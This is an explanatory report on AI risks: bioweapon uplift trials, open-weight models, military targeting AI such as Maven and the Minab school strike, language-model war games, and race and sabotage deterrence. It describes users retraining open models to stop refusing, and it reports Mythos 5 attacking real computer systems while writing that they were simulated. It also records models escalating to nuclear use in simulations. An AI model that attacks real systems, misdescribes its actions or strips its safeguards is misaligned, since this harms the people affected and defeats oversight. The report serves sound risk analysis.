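The first trials found that access to AI made little difference. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan an attack on paper, and experts judged the plans made with AI to be no more workable than those made without it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same month with 100 biologists and students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, increases small enough to be due to chance.

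Newer models helped more with written work. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25% on average and people with the model scored 63%, each with a margin of about 13 points. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic scientific training, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

An attacker with a good plan still has to carry it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with such work. 153 beginners, some with AI and some without, attempted safe laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual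 tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times, which would be a large benefit.

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by practice and struggle to write down. A beginner whose experiment fails may not know which details to tell a model, and the model can't correct a mistake that nobody describes to it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, but its biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody.

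AI may be weakening this barrier. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical questions that come up when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Yet beginners who used models from about the same time gained little in the laboratory, which suggests that a model's ability to answer such questions does not necessarily enable a novice to do the work.

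The laboratory trial is also out of date, because its models are well over a year old. A null result can quickly become outdated. In hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. Skill in the laboratory may improve more slowly, because cells take days to grow, whereas a model can practise hacking millions of times on a computer and learn at once whether it succeeded. Trials with beginners are also weak evidence of how much AI could help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill and may lack only knowledge.

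The evidence supports the claim that AI improves beginners' plans and answers, but not yet the claim that it lets them make a weapon. The laboratory trial is still worth repeating with each new generation of models, because one successful attack could kill far more people than most cyber attacks.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using its service. The company could read their requests, close their accounts and warn the victims. Developers of open-weight models lose those options because they publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy in private. Users can also retrain their copy to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't recall it.

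The Chinese company Moonshot tried to build a safeguard into the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving material about cyber attacks out of its training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). But the model's predecessor had scored only 33%, so the safeguard removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. A month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

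The result isn't surprising, because hacking relies heavily on programming and problem-solving, which developers want their models to learn. Leaving material out of the training data may work better for biology, where a dangerous project depends more on particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that small models trained without text on dangerous biology resisted extensive efforts to teach them the subject afterwards. The models could still use such information when a prompt included it.

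No public evidence links Kimi K3.1 Pro to November's attacks, and the rise had begun before Moonshot published it. The NCSC's complaint is about cheap open models in general. These models also have legitimate uses. For example, a hospital can use one to look for flaws in its own systems without sending private data to an AI company.

Open models are getting closer to the best closed ones. In 2025 AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind at hacking. In 2026 it found smaller gaps, about four months by one measure and about seven on a simulated network attack, according to The Decoder. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. A network test of the same length cost about $85 with one of two Claude Opus models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model isn't necessarily as capable.

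If open models remain four to seven months behind, one as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would become available for anyone to download sometime between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in ability, so it could take longer. Organisations would still be unwise to count on that extra time to repair their systems, because no company could switch such a model off once it was public.

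## What harm does military use of AI do now?

Armed forces use AI mainly to help choose targets and, less often, to steer weapons. The case that has caused the most alarm is an American missile strike on 28 February 2026, which hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. People still disagree about how much AI had to do with it, partly because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

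### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a lorry outside a warehouse. Image-recognition software can pick the lorry out of hours of video. Other software can check the site against satellite pictures, intercepted calls and old records, and suggest that the warehouse holds missiles. The system can rank the warehouse against other possible targets, work out which aircraft or missiles are in range, and propose which to use. Officers review the file and approve or reject the strike. The weapon may use AI to steer itself in the last seconds of flight, and afterwards software can compare new pictures with old ones to judge the damage.

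Later steps in this chain usually don't correct an early mistake. If an old record describes a school as a barracks, better ranking and guidance make the missile more likely to hit the school.

The American system Maven covers most of the chain. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. It now uses software from Palantir that gathers intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. In early 2026 it reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude. Maven is a decision-support system, because a person is supposed to approve each strike. An autonomous weapon system attacks without that approval. Navies have used limited versions for decades, such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

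In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because an officer who approves every proposal after a ten-second glance adds little to the software's decision.

Most of the documented concern is about decision-support systems, which propose targets to humans. Armed forces have used them on thousands of targets, and officers who worked with them have described them to reporters. The evidence about autonomous weapons is thinner, because wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but it didn't establish that any drone had selected a victim by itself. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes autonomous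 weapons as already a reality and spreading fast. That may well be right, but the two most cited cases, Minab and Gaza, both involve decision-support systems.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One of the buildings they hit was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. It had once been part of a neighbouring naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016. Satellite pictures from 2017 show a football pitch, and the school had its own website.

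There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the Minab strike. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to have. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) attributed the deaths to an American "targeting error" and put them at 175 or more. Later counts are lower, including a UN fact-finding mission's count of 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

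The most likely cause is out-of-date intelligence, though the evidence for this comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times reported in March that the military had probably used old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN reported in July that users had ignored warnings from intelligence systems that the information was out of date.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because American forces had knowingly run a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose.

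Stewart and Ali reported in July 2026 that members of Congress wanted to see the results of the military's inquiry into a strike on a school in Iran (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Investigators had already interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November.

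### How much did AI contribute?

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials blamed preventable failures. Trump had asked for an overwhelming assault, which left little time to compile targets. The military had gaps in its information about the site, had cut staff who worked to protect civilians, and had relied too much on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

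Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a human made the final decision, but he was speaking as an outsider.

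These statements could all be true. Software can work as designed and still retrieve an old record and recommend striking the building it describes. If an officer then approved the strike without checking, Palantir could truthfully deny a malfunction, Amodei could be right that a human decided, and the officials Bloomberg cited could be right that the military had relied on AI too much.

The public evidence is consistent with very different accounts of what the software did. Maven might have analysed recent data and wrongly classified the school as military, which would be a serious technical failure. It might have passed along an old error faster than people could check it. Or officers might have put the site on a list years ago, leaving AI with little influence on the choice. The second account fits the press reports best. Maven's records would be much better evidence than statements from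 unnamed officials, but only the US government and its contractors can see them.

Outdated data caused deadly mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military agency and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. So the children in Minab might have died even if the military had not used AI. The stronger charge against AI is that it lets an army attack far more targets in a day, while the number of people who check them stays the same or falls.

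### Minutes per target

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too much. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the computer didn't point it out. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

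A later experiment gives a slightly more hopeful result. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and that this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. But the participants were members of the public taking a survey, and they faced no pressure from a commander.

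Automation bias has already led to deaths. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down an RAF Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. The Patriot used programmed rules rather than modern AI, which suggests that the problem comes from how people work with automation and won't disappear as the software improves.

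Time pressure makes checking harder. If a number of review teams work around the clock, and each team checks one target at a time, the time available per target is

minutes per target = teams on duty × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

since a day has 1,440 minutes. The US military said it had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks of the war, or about 430 a day. The table gives the review time at that rate, at the rate of the first day, and at a slower one.

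| Targets per day | 5 teams on duty | 20 teams on duty | 100 teams on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours | 24 hours |
| 430 | 17 minutes | 67 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 29 minutes | 2.4 hours |

Keeping 20 teams on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 60 teams. These numbers are only examples, because the Pentagon hasn't published its real staffing levels.

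The table probably understates the time available for the first day's targets, because planners can prepare a list before a war starts. Twenty teams that spent ten days on 1,000 targets would have nearly five hours for each. The danger is greater when planners shorten that period, as they reportedly did in February, or when they run out of prepared targets and have to find new ones during the fighting.

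When people check the software's proposed targets less carefully, many people can die as a result, even if the software is just as accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes would let two through, while hurried reviewers who catch half would let ten through.

If CNN's account of the ignored warnings is right, automation bias can't be the whole explanation for Minab, because the officers accepted the target their computers produced but disregarded the warnings. People often disregard warnings when a system produces too many or when checking one would delay the work. More warnings therefore might not help unless someone has the time and authority to stop a strike because of them.

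### Gaza and Ukraine

Israel used AI to propose targets on a large scale in Gaza before the United States did so in Iran. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings, and another, Lavender, lists people it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation +972 Magazine published in April 2024. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was male.

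At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, denies using AI to identify militants, and says that analysts examine each target independently.

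The Gaza allegations are in one respect more serious than those about Minab, because they involve judgments that are harder to check. A recent photograph would usually show whether a building is a school. Lavender reportedly scored people on how closely their behaviour resembled that of known militants, and an analyst can't check that score with a photograph. The officers also told Abraham that commanders allowed strikes on junior militants at home even if 15 or 20 civilians might die. If that is true, much of the killing came from people's decision about how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and a perfectly accurate target list would not have prevented it.

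In Ukraine, AI matters most in the last seconds of an attack. Both sides jam radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with a drone as it nears its target. With some drones, the pilot can now mark a target, such as a tank, and the drone will follow it without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

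A human still picks the target of these drones, so they are not fully autonomous. But once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026) that the school strike in Minab, Iran, had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

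### Could AI save civilian lives?

Supporters of military AI argue that people make bad decisions when they are tired, frightened or short of information. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare every proposed target with current satellite images and lists of schools and hospitals. Doing this properly might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, which anyone could have found online. Better guidance can also let an army use one small warhead where it once would have dropped several large bombs.

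The Ukrainian figures support part of this argument. AI guidance clearly helps weapons hit the point they are aimed at, but precision can also mean aiming only at legitimate targets. The Tomahawk that hit the school was precise in the first sense, and its accuracy made the error deadlier.

The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason not to take the makers' promises on trust, but it can't settle the matter either, because civilian deaths also depend on where the fighting takes place and how much harm commanders will accept, and nobody knows how the same wars would have gone without the technology.

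AI could make each strike safer and still kill more civilians if it lets an army strike more often. For example, an army might make 250 strikes a month without AI and hit the wrong target in 4% of them, or 10 strikes. If it made 1,000 strikes with AI and got 2% wrong, it would hit the wrong target 20 times, twice as many mistakes despite halving the error rate. However, the extra strikes might end the war sooner, which would count in their favour.

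Better data would narrow this disagreement. Armies would need to record how many targets a system proposed, how many the reviewers rejected, how long each review took, and at what stage each known error began. Independent investigators would need to count the dead, because an army that doesn't know it hit a family will record the strike as a success. Researchers could then compare strikes that used AI with strikes of the same kind that didn't, using similar weapons in similar places.

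Armies could also run a safer experiment before the next war by planting errors in old target files, such as listing a school as the barracks it used to be, and giving the files to officers working with and without AI under different time limits. The results would show how many errors each group caught and how sharply its performance fell as it had less time. No army has published such a test of the systems used in Iran or Gaza, so there isn't enough evidence to say confidently whether AI has made those wars more or less humane.

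### The law and the UN talks

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies whether or not an army uses AI. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions, including checking what they are about to hit. These duties fall on people and states, so a commander can't pass them to a computer or use its recommendation as an excuse for skipping a check that was possible.

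The laws of war are harder to enforce when an officer relies on AI to help choose targets. A war crime generally requires intent or recklessness, and an officer who sincerely trusted a system with a good record may have shown neither. The company that built the system can say that the military chose the target, and the military can classify the evidence. Perhaps nobody will stand trial, though the state may still owe compensation.

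The UN talks deal only with autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The ICRC wants a new protocol to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. For all others, the protocol would limit the kinds of target and where, when and for how long an army could use them. A naval gun that fires only at missiles could remain legal under these rules.

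In August the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed their call for binding rules and warned that "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Most governments at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November seemed to agree. The 98 states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* include some that were only open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

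But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker during the last night. In the draft at about two in the morning on 21 November, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

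The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide later whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting defended this as a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement watered down. Løvold, whose organisation favours a treaty, thinks states serious about regulation will have to pursue it elsewhere. His account is partisan, but the final wording supports his main complaint, because Russia and the United States can each still block a binding protocol in 2028.

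Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Five European countries that border Russia or feel threatened by it have recently left the landmine treaty. Governments fear giving up a weapon that an enemy might keep, and that fear could also make AI a cause of war.

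Autonomous weapons would also be difficult to define, and a House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that Britain had no working definition of them. Even a strong treaty banning them would leave a large gap. It would not have applied to the strike on Minab if an officer approved it, as Amodei and Petraeus suppose. Rules on decision support would have to cover matters such as how old a target record can be, how long a review must take and whether the army has to keep a log that investigators can read.

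### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary.

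The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use. It objected that a private company shouldn't be able to decide what an elected government's armed forces may do, or withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. That is a reasonable worry about relying on one supplier. But "any lawful purpose" is broad, because American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy does require "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a defence secretary can change it.

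On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

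OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and said it contained similar protections. So a company's refusal may have more effect on which model the military uses than on what the military does with it. Contract terms are also hard to enforce on secret networks, where the supplier may not see how officers use its product. Months after Minab, Amodei still couldn't say whether Claude had played any part.

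Neither of Anthropic's limits covered Maven. Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses, and he was content for them to continue. If the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, it could still have used Claude to help choose targets in Iran.

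## Could military AI or a race for superintelligence start a war?

Military AI could start a war if leaders in a crisis act on bad advice from an AI system, or have too little time to question it. A race for superintelligence could start one if a government expects a rival's system to be so powerful that fighting might seem better than letting the rival finish it. The evidence on the first danger comes mostly from simulations, and the case for the second is largely theoretical.

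### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each. The models could choose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear attacks. All five escalated at first, and they tended to build up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict.

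Nuclear attacks were rare in all but one model. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. That model once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for launching one.

Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones went further. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. By his count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, but the game's accident rule, which sometimes pushes a move further than the player intended,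 turned it into all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

The 95% figure counts every game that reached a certain point on Payne's scale of escalation, and some of the steps above that point are threats rather than strikes. The rules also gave a model that was simply trying to win a reason to escalate, because the side that escalated further on a turn usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight.

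A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave less alarming results. It put single decisions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because a small risk per decision can add up to a large risk over a whole crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, for a total of about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one strike.

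The benchmark's more worrying result is how often the models changed their answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on 24% of the crisis questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The answers also varied with the country being advised. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies, but the variation between identical questions is not. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on one nuclear decision in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

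### Are people any calmer?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games, so their results can't show that AI is more warlike than human leaders. The best human comparison is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). It gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and ran the same game with three OpenAI models. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. They differed on the rest, but were not always more aggressive. For example, they were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were also more inclined to let an AI weapon pick targets.

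The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to how those players acted. That is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting how a particular foreign leader will react.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with students in four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round. In the second, they matched between 16% and 33% of the time, roughly what random guessing would produce with three to six options per question. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalating under pressure is not unique to machines.

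### From the game to the command centre

Payne himself points out that no government has proposed letting a chatbot launch missiles. In the United States, a launch order has to come from the president, and officers have to authenticate it and carry it out, so a model that chose nuclear war in a game would have no direct way to start a real one. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

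The models may also behave differently because they are playing a game. When *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* put the decision to models directly, several refused to answer, but all nine took part when it presented the same decision as a move in an academic exercise. A model might be more careful if it thought the missiles were real. It might also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it attacked real computer systems while writing that they were simulated.

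War games are better at revealing how a model's advice can go wrong. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until Payne gave it a deadline, so a defence ministry that tested a model only in scenarios without deadlines could badly misjudge it. Answers can also vary between runs, so an official who asked once and got a cautious recommendation would not know that the next run might have suggested a nuclear threat.

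A false alarm in 1983 shows how a warning system could mislead someone who still had the final say. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a mistake, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. If an AI system had combined that signal with other data and put the probability of an attack at 95%, Petrov might have found it much harder to disagree, especially if he couldn't see how the system had reached its figure.

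AI could also make such mistakes less likely by checking a warning against more evidence than an officer could read in ten minutes. Whether it would help overall depends on how reliable it is in situations that have almost never happened, where there is the least data to train or test it on.

### Promises about nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI.

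Governments' promises to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions differ in what they cover. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out the warnings and assessments that lead to the decision. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The Trump administration made a similar promise in May 2026.

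Even the broader promise doesn't specify how much a person has to check. If a leader ordered a launch because of a mistaken AI assessment, a human would still have been in the loop. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that states had no shared understanding of terms such as "human control". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define the term. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

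New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the Biden–Xi statement was easy to agree on because leaders were unlikely to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway. That is probably true of Washington and Beijing. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and think that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. It reportedly still relied on a few officers in a bunker, but it shows how fear of a first strike can push a government towards automation.

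### Why rivals might race

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival might win, the race might lead to war, or everyone might lose control of the result. Reducing one danger can worsen another. For example, a government that slows down to make its system safe gives its rival more time to overtake it.

A simple game illustrates the problem. Two states, A and B, can each develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, they finish together and each gets a payoff of 70. Racing risks a catastrophe, which gives each state a payoff of −100. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one state races and 20% if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

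The table gives A's average payoff under two beliefs about winning. In the first, winning is decisive, so the winner gets 100 and the loser 0. In the second, it brings only a modest lead, so the winner gets 80 and the loser 60. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| A's choice | Decisive, B careful | Decisive, B races | Modest lead, B careful | Modest lead, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | −10 | 70 | 44 |
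| Race | 80 | 20 | 62 | 36 |

For example, if winning is decisive and only A races, A gets 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80.

If both states think winning is decisive, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 20 each, when they could have had 70 each by being careful. If they think winning brings only a modest lead, each does better by being careful. The risk of catastrophe is the same in both cases, and only the states' beliefs about winning differ.

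These numbers are invented, and other numbers can produce a different game. Suppose winning is still decisive but racing is twice as dangerous, with a 20% risk if one state races and 40% if both do. If B is careful, A gets 70 from being careful and 60 from racing. If B races, A gets −20 from being careful and −10 from racing. Each state now does best by doing what the other does, so being able to check on each other could prevent a race that neither wants.

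Developers in a real race would probably have less time for safety work, move researchers and chips from it to other projects, and withhold results that could help a rival avoid an accident. The least cautious developer could also decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them went ahead.

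### Why a state might strike first

A state too far behind to race might consider attacking its rival's data centres. Suppose it thinks an attack has a 70% chance of stopping the rival, which it values at 40 after allowing for the attack's drawbacks, and a 30% chance of leading to nuclear war, which it values at −100. The attack is then worth −2 on average. That is a terrible gamble, but if winning the race gives a decisive advantage, waiting is worth −10, so attacking looks slightly better. If winning gives only a modest lead, waiting is worth 44 and attacking makes no sense.

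States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to become too strong, but Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that AI would lead to one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over computer research that looks harmless.

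Their doubts would be weaker if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. A race would also raise the stakes over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

AI makes it hard for rivals to judge each other's strength. Governments can count a rival's missile silos in satellite images, but those images don't show how capable its AI models are or whether it has secretly broken into their military networks. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing it would win. Leaders might also use their hidden missiles early if they believed, even wrongly, that AI could find them.

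### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way to stop the race in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that is supposed to deter a nuclear attack. Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to try.

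*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate. A rival might start by launching cyber attacks or corrupting a model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the supply of chips. Ideally, the threat of sabotage would be enough to deter states from provocative projects.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing is different. A nuclear power can retaliate after missiles have hit it, as long as some of its own weapons survive. A state relying on MAIM has to act before the dangerous system exists, on evidence that may be ambiguous. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, points out that the plan assumes rivals can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

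That assumption looks doubtful. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much AI research there had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. Suppose one in twenty large AI projects is dangerous, and spies flag 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the others. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so sabotaging all of them would hit about twice as many harmless projects as dangerous ones.

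Sabotage might also fail. Damaging a data centre delays a project, but the developer may have copies of its model elsewhere, and better methods could eventually let people build superintelligence with much less hardware. Wildeford rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to make those threats stable and predictable. This argument supports managing sabotage more than it supports relying on it. Governments could agree in advance which activities would provoke a response, and could build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Neither step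 would help much if governments couldn't tell what was happening inside the data centres.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

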